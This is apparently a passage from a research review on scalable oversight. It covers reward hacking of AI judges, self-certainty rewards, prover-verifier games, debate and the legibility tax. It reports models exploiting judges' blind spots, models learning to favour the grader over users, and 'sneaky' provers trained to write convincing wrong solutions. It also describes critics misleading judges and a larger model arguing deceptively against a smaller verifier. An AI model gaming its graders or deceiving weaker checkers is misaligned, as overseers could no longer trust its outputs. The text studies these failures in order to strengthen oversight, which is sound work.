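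The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. All the evidence comes from one training run, and most of it is from coding. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader.

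If a model has learned this habit, the judge's confident errors become more dangerous. In the paint example, a model that follows the judge would write solution C if it predicted that the judge would check layout but not arithmetic. The habit earns full reward on problems the judge scores correctly, so training on those problems wouldn't discourage it.

### Rewarding a model for its own certainty

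When a model is rewarded for its own certainty, it both generates the outputs and judges them. Training therefore changes the generator and the judge at the same time, and the score isn't checked against anything outside the model.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method whose only reward is the *self-certainty* of an answer:

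self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

where p is the model's list of probabilities for the next token and U gives every token the same probability. A closely related method rewards negative entropy, the average of −H(p). With a vocabulary of four tokens, raising the favourite's probability from 0.70 to 0.97 raises self-certainty from 0.43 to 2.08 nats and lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.17. Entropy can't fall below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always earn more by becoming more certain.

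These rewards work at first. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, reports that maximising confidence through reinforcement learning significantly improved reasoning in 2025 experiments. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They show that rewarding a model for certainty, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, *sharpens* it, making its existing preferences stronger.

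Suppose a model favours the right answer on 80% of questions and a wrong answer on the other 20%. It gives its favoured answer 60% of the time, and on the questions where that answer is wrong, it gives the right one the remaining 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 56%. If training gives a reward of 1 for the favoured answer, with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, that answer's share rises from 60% to 92% on every question, and accuracy rises to 75%. More training can bring accuracy close to 80% but no higher, because the model becomes equally certain of its wrong answers on the other 20% of questions. For a model that is usually wrong, the same reward would lower accuracy from the start.

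This example predicts that performance will level off, but He and colleagues found that it rose and then fell with every such reward they tried. A real model can become more certain in ways unrelated to the answer it gives most often, such as repeating itself or writing very short answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, reports that minimising entropy eventually leads to overconfidence, missing transition words and degraded reasoning. In He and colleagues' experiments, the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also concludes that a model's initial logical ability determines whether such training is stable.

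He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised sets of questions avoided collapse even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong. They also found preliminary signs that a model can keep improving if the reward comes from checking answers, in domains where checking is easier than solving. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training framework that offers self-certainty and entropy rewards alongside methods that combine trusted labels with evidence from the model's own answers. Some of its configurations did better on standard maths and reasoning tests with 10% of the labels than ordinary training did with all of them.

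### When self-confidence is informative

The best results for self-confidence come from using it to judge finished solutions, not from training a model to increase it. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored each maths solution by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the solution's final answer. The test used sets of ten solutions written by various models, with only one correct solution in each set. The same 7-billion-parameter model did the judging in each case.

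| How the model chose a solution | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% |
| Its average certainty over the whole solution | 2.1% |
| A score it wrote when asked to grade the solution | 13.3% |
| Its probability of saying "yes" when asked if the solution was correct | 16.6% |
| Its confidence in the final answer | 27.1% |

A 32-billion-parameter model using confidence in the final answer chose correctly 40.2% of the time, better than most reward models trained for the purpose. But confidence averaged over the whole solution did much worse than chance. Intuitor and the entropy methods also average over every token, including the many that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. The comparison is imperfect, since those methods score a model's own text and compare answers to the same question, but it shows that results depend heavily on where in the text one measures confidence.

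Du and colleagues also trained the model, which raised its correct choices from 27.1% to 38.7% after two rounds. They used an answer key to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the model to prefer the correct ones, so this method resembles the signed margin more than a reward for certainty alone.

Once a model has learned to reason at length, its confidence in its final answer can stop being a useful sign of whether the answer is correct. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about security alerts and then label each one malicious or benign. By the time the model reached the label, its reasoning had already stated the conclusion, so the label's probability was close to 1 whether it was right or wrong. They trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate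 whether the label was correct. At a confidence threshold chosen for automatic handling, the two models together identified 64.8% of the benign alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model that labelled alerts without reasoning. When an untrained judge replaced the second model, the system identified none. At the same threshold, the two trained models' precision on benign alerts fell from 98.0% on the validation data to 90.8% on later alerts.

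### Certainty that measures simplicity

Text-to-image models are an especially clear example of how a model's certainty can measure something other than correctness. Researchers measure such a model's confidence in a finished picture by adding noise to the picture and testing how accurately the model can identify that noise. The model's self-confidence is −log MSE(prompt), where MSE(prompt) is its average squared error when it sees the prompt. An earlier method called SOLACE used this score as a reward.

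Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, had an image generator make 16 pictures for each prompt and compared its confidence in each picture with the picture's complexity, estimated from compressed file size. The correlation was −0.75 for prompts that asked for particular arrangements of objects and −0.74 for prompts that asked for written text. The generator's confidence was highest for simple pictures, such as those with flat backgrounds. When two pictures for the same prompt differed in correctness, its confidence was higher for the better one in 48% of object pairs and 51% of text pairs, which is no better than chance.

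They then trained a generator to raise this confidence. Its scores fell from 0.69 to 0.47 for arranging objects correctly and from 0.63 to 0.45 for writing the requested text, and its pictures became much simpler. But the publicly released SOLACE model scored about the same as the untrained generator, so the damage depends on the training details.

Their remedy, which gives the paper its name, is to measure how much the prompt helps:

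reward = log MSE(no prompt) − log MSE(prompt)

A plain picture might have an error of 0.11 without the prompt and 0.10 with it. A detailed picture that matches the prompt might have errors of 0.45 and 0.30. The self-confidence reward is higher for the plain picture, at 2.30 against 1.20. The new reward is higher for the detailed one, at 0.41 against 0.10, because simplicity lowers both errors and so cancels out.

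This reward ranked the better picture higher in 60% of pairs for objects and 63% for text. Training on it raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.70, and also improved several measures of human preference that were not part of the reward. That is a real gain for a reward that uses no labels, but it still ranks about four pairs in ten wrongly. It also rewards relevance more directly than truth. A similar reward for text might penalise generic filler well, but solution C would probably earn a high reward despite its division error, because it uses all the details of the paint problem.

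### Adding judges or limiting the reward

A developer can reward the average score of several judges, so that their mistakes partly cancel. In the first example of this section, selecting the best of 16 answers with one judge raised true quality by 1.25. Averaging four judges with independent errors would raise it by 1.58, and a perfect judge would raise it by 1.77. If half the variance of each judge's error is common to all of them, the gain from four judges falls to 1.39, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 1.44.

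Real judges share errors. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, including one by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Lee and colleagues also describe ensembles as a partial remedy for image generators. Zhao and colleagues found that a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same judge did not reliably defend against near-empty answers and could make the problem worse.

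Penalising disagreement makes better use of the same judges. The reward becomes

average score − λ · standard deviation of the scores

Suppose three judges give solution C scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, because only one of them checks the division, and all three give solution B 0.60. C has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.60, but with λ = 1 the penalty for disagreement lowers C's score to 0.34, so B wins. Some theory supports such caution. Aouad and colleagues describe a proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues (2023) that, for a simple class of rewards, training on the best estimate of the reward can fail where training on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the preference data cover the relevant outputs. But if all three judges miss the error and give C 0.90, the penalty is zero. The penalty discourages exploits that divide the judges, so the best way left to earn reward is through exploits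 that all of them miss.

Capping the reward helps only if the cap is in the right place. A judge that answers yes or no already gives a capped reward, and such judges accepted the near-empty answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the scale stopped at 9, and the generators reached the top score while true quality fell. A cap below the score at which quality peaks would work like stopping training early, which helps against a gradual decline but not against a worthless answer that scores just below the cap. A developer also needs some other measure of quality to find that peak.

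Repairing a known flaw in the judge has the largest measured effect. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the near-empty answers in the tests, even though those answers had not appeared in the added examples. The 7-billion-parameter version agreed with people as well as before. This repair protects against one family of exploits. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of worthless answer, and the generator switched to another kind. They had correctly predicted the new kind in three of the four runs.

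### Testing with a judge that took no part in training

A held-out judge can reveal when to stop training, though it doesn't change what the generator learns. Gao and colleagues' gold model showed that quality had peaked while the training judge's scores were still rising, and outside measures revealed the failure of self-confidence as a reward for Lee and colleagues' image generator. The test works when the held-out judge has different weaknesses from the training judge.

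Liu and colleagues' results show how testing with a separate judge can fail. Their generators found exploits that worked on both the training judge and the gold judge when the training judge had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, the generators again exploited only the training judge, and the gold judge's scores revealed the problem. A developer should therefore avoid testing with a judge that helped to train the one in use. Even this isn't enough, because GPT-4.1 hadn't helped to train the judge and still preferred the misleading outputs.

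Agreement on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether two judges share such weaknesses. Before any generator was trained against them, Liu and colleagues' best judges with and without reasoning had agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.88 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training against them then had opposite effects on the gold score. The researchers discovered that the apparent success was false by reading the answers, as no automatic score had shown it. Reading the answers remains a necessary check, even though training can also produce outputs that mislead people.

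## Can a game between provers and a verifier make confidence track correctness?

A generator trained hard enough against a fixed judge finds the judge's confident errors. A developer can instead alternate between training the generator to find wrong outputs that get high scores and training the judge to reject them. This is a *prover-verifier game*, in which the generator is the *prover* and the judge is the *verifier*. The developer hopes that after enough rounds only correct outputs can get a high score.

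### Proofs from an untrusted source

The games borrow from *interactive proofs*, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true statement, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. Suppose the statement is that 8,633 is not prime. A verifier that can multiply but can't find factors could ask the prover for two factors greater than 1, receive 89 and 97, and accept after checking that their product is 8,633. No prover could supply such a pair for a prime number, so the verifier's acceptance is trustworthy whatever the prover's motives.

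In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted neural networks to discover such checks themselves. The prover receives a yes-or-no problem and sends a message to the verifier, which outputs a score s, its estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. The verifier minimises −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover minimises −log s whatever the correct answer is, so it always pushes the verifier towards yes. Their objectives therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

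Whether the game produces real checking depends on which player commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the problem. Anil and colleagues searched all eight possible orders for *equilibria*, pairs of strategies that neither player gains by changing. A player who leads chooses knowing that the other will respond as well as possible.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits before the prover and before seeing the problem (two orders) | Every equilibrium is a complete and sound check |
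| Both commit at once, then see the problem | A complete and sound check is an equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover |
| The prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the problem | The prover sends messages that reveal nothing |
| The verifier sees the problem before committing (four orders) | The verifier can fix on the right answer to that one problem and learn no check |

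A prover that commits before the verifier has an incentive to send uninformative messages. Suppose half the answers are yes. If the messages reveal which half, the verifier can respond with scores of 0.99 and 0.01, and the prover's average loss is 2.31. If they reveal nothing, the verifier scores everything at 0.50 and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the verifier has already committed to rejecting unproved claims, withholding information no longer helps the prover, which does best by proving whatever it can.

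One of their experiments used small images that each contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could inspect only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign. When the colour didn't support the answer it was arguing for, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected them.

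The verifier's high accuracy during training could have come from a "tell", a habit of the prover that gives away the answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier, trained the prover further against it, and then optimised the messages directly. The verifier withstood both attacks almost perfectly. A second verifier accepted every false claim under the same attacks. It had been trained with a prover that always argued for the correct answer, so its training had never required it to check the prover's claims.

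### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models. Their prover writes a complete solution to a maths problem, and the verifier scores whether the final answer is correct. One model plays two prover roles, depending on its prompt. In the *helpful* role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, under the pretext of making a study aid. This role resembles Morgana's in Merlin-Arthur classifiers.

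Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to any incorrect solution that a prover from the same model family could write. Kirchner and colleagues limit soundness to one model family because the verifier only has to catch incorrect solutions from the kind of model whose answers it will judge.

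Their theorem connects these properties to the prover's reward r(s, q), where s is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward must satisfy

r(s₁, 1) > r(s₂, 0) for all scores s₁ and s₂

r(s₁, 1) > r(s₂, 1) whenever s₁ > s₂

A prover gets more reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it gets more reward for a higher score. The verifier minimises its classification error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. Under these conditions, the game is complete and sound exactly when the players are at an equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

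Solution C to the paint problem shows why. It has neat steps and a division error. If the verifier scores C at 0.90 and every other wrong solution at 0, a sneaky prover gets the most reward by writing C. The verifier then has a large error, which it could have avoided by scoring C at 0. A leading verifier accounts for the prover's response, so scoring C at 0.90 can't be part of an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Language models respond partly at random and can represent only some such rules. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error. A verifier with unlimited ability could, but it would hardly need a prover, while a small model may be unable to tell A from C at all. Anil and colleagues explicitly make the equivalent assumption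 that a complete and sound verifier is among those available. The theorem therefore shows that the game has the right equilibrium, but not that training will get close to it. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In their main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They took a set of school maths problems with known answers, added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT, and gave half to each player so that the two never trained on the same problem. Each round then had four steps:

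1. Train a verifier on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each.
2. Freeze the verifier and train a prover against it by reinforcement learning, choosing the helpful or sneaky role at random and applying a small KL penalty.
3. Stop when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
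4. Add solutions from the new prover to the mixture for the next verifier.

Both players restart from their original weights in every round, and the number of solutions per problem stays the same, so a later verifier can be sounder only because it has learned from a wider range of deceptions.

The verifier's output V is an unbounded number instead of a probability. Training compares a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and minimises

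−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect)) + λ · V²

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and the second term keeps the scores centred near zero. If the correct solution leads by 2, the first term is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the term is 2.13. This teaches the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem. It doesn't make V a calibrated estimate that a solution is correct, so a developer who wanted to escalate doubtful cases would still have to choose a threshold using labelled outputs.

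### What the three rewards pay

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards:

- *Signed relative convincingness* pays −1 if V′ is zero or negative. If V′ is positive, it pays V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't.
- *Correctness-gated convincingness* pays V for a solution that fits the role and −2 for one that doesn't.
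- *Score only* pays V and has no roles.

Suppose the four paint solutions form one batch, with invented scores that average 0.3.

| Solution | V | V′ | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, clear) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| B (correct, tangled) | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
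| C (incorrect, neat) | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| D (incorrect, obvious) | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |

An ordinary signed margin would give a helpful prover a reward of 1.9 for D, because the verifier correctly rejects it with confidence. The flat −1 removes that reward, so a helpful prover never gets a positive reward for making a mistake obvious. It can even get a smaller penalty for hiding one, since the penalty is 0.8 for C and 1 for D. The penalty exceeds 1 only if the mistake's score is more than 1 above the average. The game therefore trains the prover for justified acceptance, meaning correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Only the verifier learns to recognise errors, and the reward doesn't teach the helpful prover to make its mistakes easy to reject confidently when it can't solve a problem.

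The flat −1 also breaks the theorem's first condition, because the correct solution B earns less than C in the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues did this deliberately, so that convincing the verifier would take priority over fitting the role.

The gated reward follows the theorem more closely but worked less well. Sneaky provers did not consistently need more training to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier learn which role had written a solution instead of whether it was right. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It could still do so easily under the gated reward, but under signed relative convincingness it was close to guessing by the last round. A sneaky prover that must above all be convincing has a stronger incentive to write like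 the helpful one. Better tuning or more rounds might still have made the gated reward work.

### What the provers and verifiers learned

With signed relative convincingness, the helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. They had 45 seconds for each solution and saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. By the end of training, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

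Training only for correctness, by contrast, made solutions harder to judge, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. But the resulting model solved more problems than the helpful prover did. This gap is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee try to avoid it by training a separate model to rewrite solutions.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One early solution, to a problem about unsold lemonade, speculated about the seller's relatives, while Solution C comes from a later round. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the incorrect solutions, the average rating rose from round to round, but the lowest rating stayed very low. The solutions had become sound apart from one flaw, which GPT-4 could still find. Contractors caught most sneaky solutions at first and fewer in later rounds.

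The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to attack them, using each of the three rewards, and the attacks needed more training steps against later verifiers. Attacks on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size succeeded within 8,000 steps only in the first round. Two of the three attacks could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round. Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from many candidates when half were wrong. These results don't establish soundness, because a longer or different attack might still succeed.

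Training dynamics were similar for verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive filler about defining "useful concepts". With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, and later verifiers were no more robust than earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

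The score-only version tested whether retraining the verifier is enough without the two roles. In each round, the prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct, and the next verifier learned from those solutions. This over-optimisation generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifiers did become sounder. Their resistance to the other two attacks rose only sometimes. Human accuracy on the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, so a verifier can evidently become harder to exploit without the prover's solutions becoming easier for people to check.

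### Limits of the evidence

The human results for sneaky solutions, for the score-only version and for the verifier as large as the prover all come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. They may have improved with practice or grown tired, and either would look like an effect of training. Fatigue alone could explain a decline on sneaky solutions, and practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change in the score-only test. The rise in accuracy on helpful solutions is much better supported because it comes from the main study, which assigned solutions to contractors at random.

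Every experiment used one set of fairly easy school maths problems with standard solutions. The starting prover had already trained on some of them, although a run without that maths training showed similar dynamics. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for signed relative convincingness at one verifier size, then used the same mixture for the gated reward, which may have put the gated reward at a disadvantage.

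A more basic limit is that the method needs known correct answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility would carry over to problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

A verifier that reads one message can check fewer kinds of claim than one that can ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also prove that Anil and colleagues' equilibrium result depends on restricting the players' strategies, for example to provers that always send the same message for the same problem. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a sound check even when a sound check exists.

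Their own protocol lets the players exchange several messages and replaces average error with worst-case error. Let L₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any problem whose answer is yes, and L₀ the same for problems whose answer is no. The verifier minimises L₁ + L₀, and the prover minimises L₁ − L₀. Equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first correspond to valid interactive proofs. The worst case matters because a rare exploit, like the one in the earlier best-of-n example, barely changes a judge's average error but brings its worst-case error close to 1.

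In one experiment, the players had to decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds. The multi-message protocols raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone and reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts.

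Part of the gain in accuracy probably reflects a weak baseline. The lone verifier began by rejecting too much, and training made this worse because the verifier learned only from its own correct guesses. Replacing some guesses with the true label raised its accuracy considerably but changed the accuracy of the multi-message protocols little. It also reduced the worst-case errors of every protocol. The training did not use the more advanced methods that the researchers' theory recommends for finding equilibria, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly.

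More questions help only if the verifier knows enough to ask good ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which a false claim survives each round with probability at most q and so survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. If q is 0.5, a false claim has at most about a 3% chance of surviving five rounds. If the verifier lacks the relevant knowledge, q may be close to 1 and extra rounds help little. The paper's strong results on a set of graduate-level science questions came from chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover.

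*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested deception on the same kind of question without training either model. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 argued for a wrong answer, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted it in 12 of 198 attempts. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to maintain a convincing defence, the number rose to 18. According to the paper, two scripted strategies don't establish how often a prover could succeed if it adapted to the verifier.

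### Replacing true answers with a critic

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models compete to convince a judge. The second model can point out errors that the judge would miss, so the game can run without an answer key.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both a generator that wrote solutions and a critic that looked for flaws in them. A frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times after reading the critique. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

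Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's agreement with the true answers fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the true answers for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training on the true answers. The stability is more valuable than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

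Slower training may explain part of the delay, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. It is less likely to explain the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

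A critic also has to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training on five pairings of models and tasks. The judge's classification score rose by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and did not improve in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

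### Errors that neither side can find

A critic may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that each range contains no factors. At least one assertion is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. When the honest debater challenges one range, the dishonest debater divides that range again.

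Their remedy lets the second player be unsure. The prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, assigns them probabilities. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. In the next round she breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob's new probabilities imply a new probability for it. If Bob first said 0.9 and his new probabilities imply 0.6, Alice earns 0.3 times the stake if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low". In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

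This game directly affects confidence because Alice gains whenever she can predict the direction of Bob's error. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten assertions a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob's error is only 0.1. If she does this again, his error in the next round is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither player can locate.

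Bob can also reject a sound argument by doubting every part of it slightly. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall verdict changes with probability at most ρ · ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the verdict takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For a proof whose ten steps must all be right, ρ is 10, because small doubts about each step can add up.

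The guarantees depend on ρ and on the number of rounds d. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. Bob can always limit her to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that he can shrink by using more computation. With three rounds, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the ten-step proof, so long and delicate arguments give a much weaker training signal. Bob's computing costs also grow exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step.

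Soundness holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol errs by rejecting true claims that depend on precise chains of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software and using the debate for messier evidence. An earlier version of their main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected. The result also holds only on average, so it gives the players an incentive to answer correctly but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each question.

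A similar condition applies even with a single prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies computations that call on human judgement many times. It cites a proof that no efficient check works for all such computations, because some results depend on every judgement. But if a result can change only when more than a small share of the judgements are wrong, the verifier can check a sample. For example, if a false result requires at least 1% of the judgements to be wrong, about 300 random checks are enough, as in the earlier audit of decided cases, however many judgements there are. A contract that one bad clause would ruin doesn't meet this condition.

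### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models in prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They first used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in each role and later tried 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Larger language models judged the final subclaims in place of people. They trained the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to those judgements, and the prover every fifth iteration to maximise its reward.

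The estimator's errors kept fluctuating, and the smallest version's accuracy stayed around 60%. That version's prover barely changed from its starting point and usually earned a negative reward. The larger versions did no better. In one transcript, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's answers were close to 0.5 throughout.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. They call the mismatch structural, but say the results don't refute the theory, and list small models, shallow debates and noisy judgements among the limitations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. Because the prover hardly changed, the study provides little evidence about where its incentives would eventually lead. The study also didn't measure hidden flaws, the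 problem the protocol addresses. It does show that a correct equilibrium is little help if the players can't yet write coherent subclaims or give informative probabilities, because the reward then has almost nothing to reinforce.

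## Can correctness and ease of checking be trained separately?

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This gap of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax. A developer might avoid it by having one model find the answer and another explain it to the overseer.

### What the tax measures

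The term builds on *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022), which defines a *performance tax* as any performance a model loses when developers make it safer. Leike suggests measuring this tax by the extra computation the model needs to recover the lost performance. For example, if the model must always write two answers and keep the better one to recover it, the tax is 100%.

If each of the helpful prover's attempts had an independent 60% chance of success, two attempts would include a correct one 84% of the time, so making up the missing 20 points would also take about 100% more compute. The real figure is probably higher, because attempts tend to fail on the same hard problems and someone has to recognise the correct one. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax of this kind could lose a company many customers, but that a tax of 1,000% or more might be acceptable for AI systems doing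 safety research, which don't compete in a market.

One reason for the tax is that a language model reasons by writing. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so trying a problem in several ways can help it find the answer, even though the result is tiring to read. A reward for convincing the verifier discourages this useful but untidy writing. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have limited the prover's accuracy by training its working to be legible.

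Their figure also depends on details of the experiment. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same model was learning to write wrong answers in its sneaky role. The comparison depends too on when the correctness-only model stops training, since an earlier version would have been less accurate and more legible. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

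### How well weaker models follow stronger ones

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar conflict in 12 open models that reason at length before answering. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning on competition maths, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They then cut the reasoning off at different points and had two small models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, continue from there. Their main measure is

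transfer utility = the small models' accuracy, averaged over all the cut-off points

For the paint problem, reasoning that includes the total area of 1,150 square feet early on would help a small model finish, but reasoning with nothing useful before the answer of three gallons would not. The comparison covers only problems that all the large models solved, so a model can't score well just by being right more often.

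The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly but came 11th out of 12 on transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, which barely changed when they allowed for length. The correlation between the 12 models' overall ranks on the two measures is weaker, at about −0.17. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 was near the top on both. Accurate models can evidently write reasoning that weaker models can use, but training for accuracy doesn't ensure that they will.

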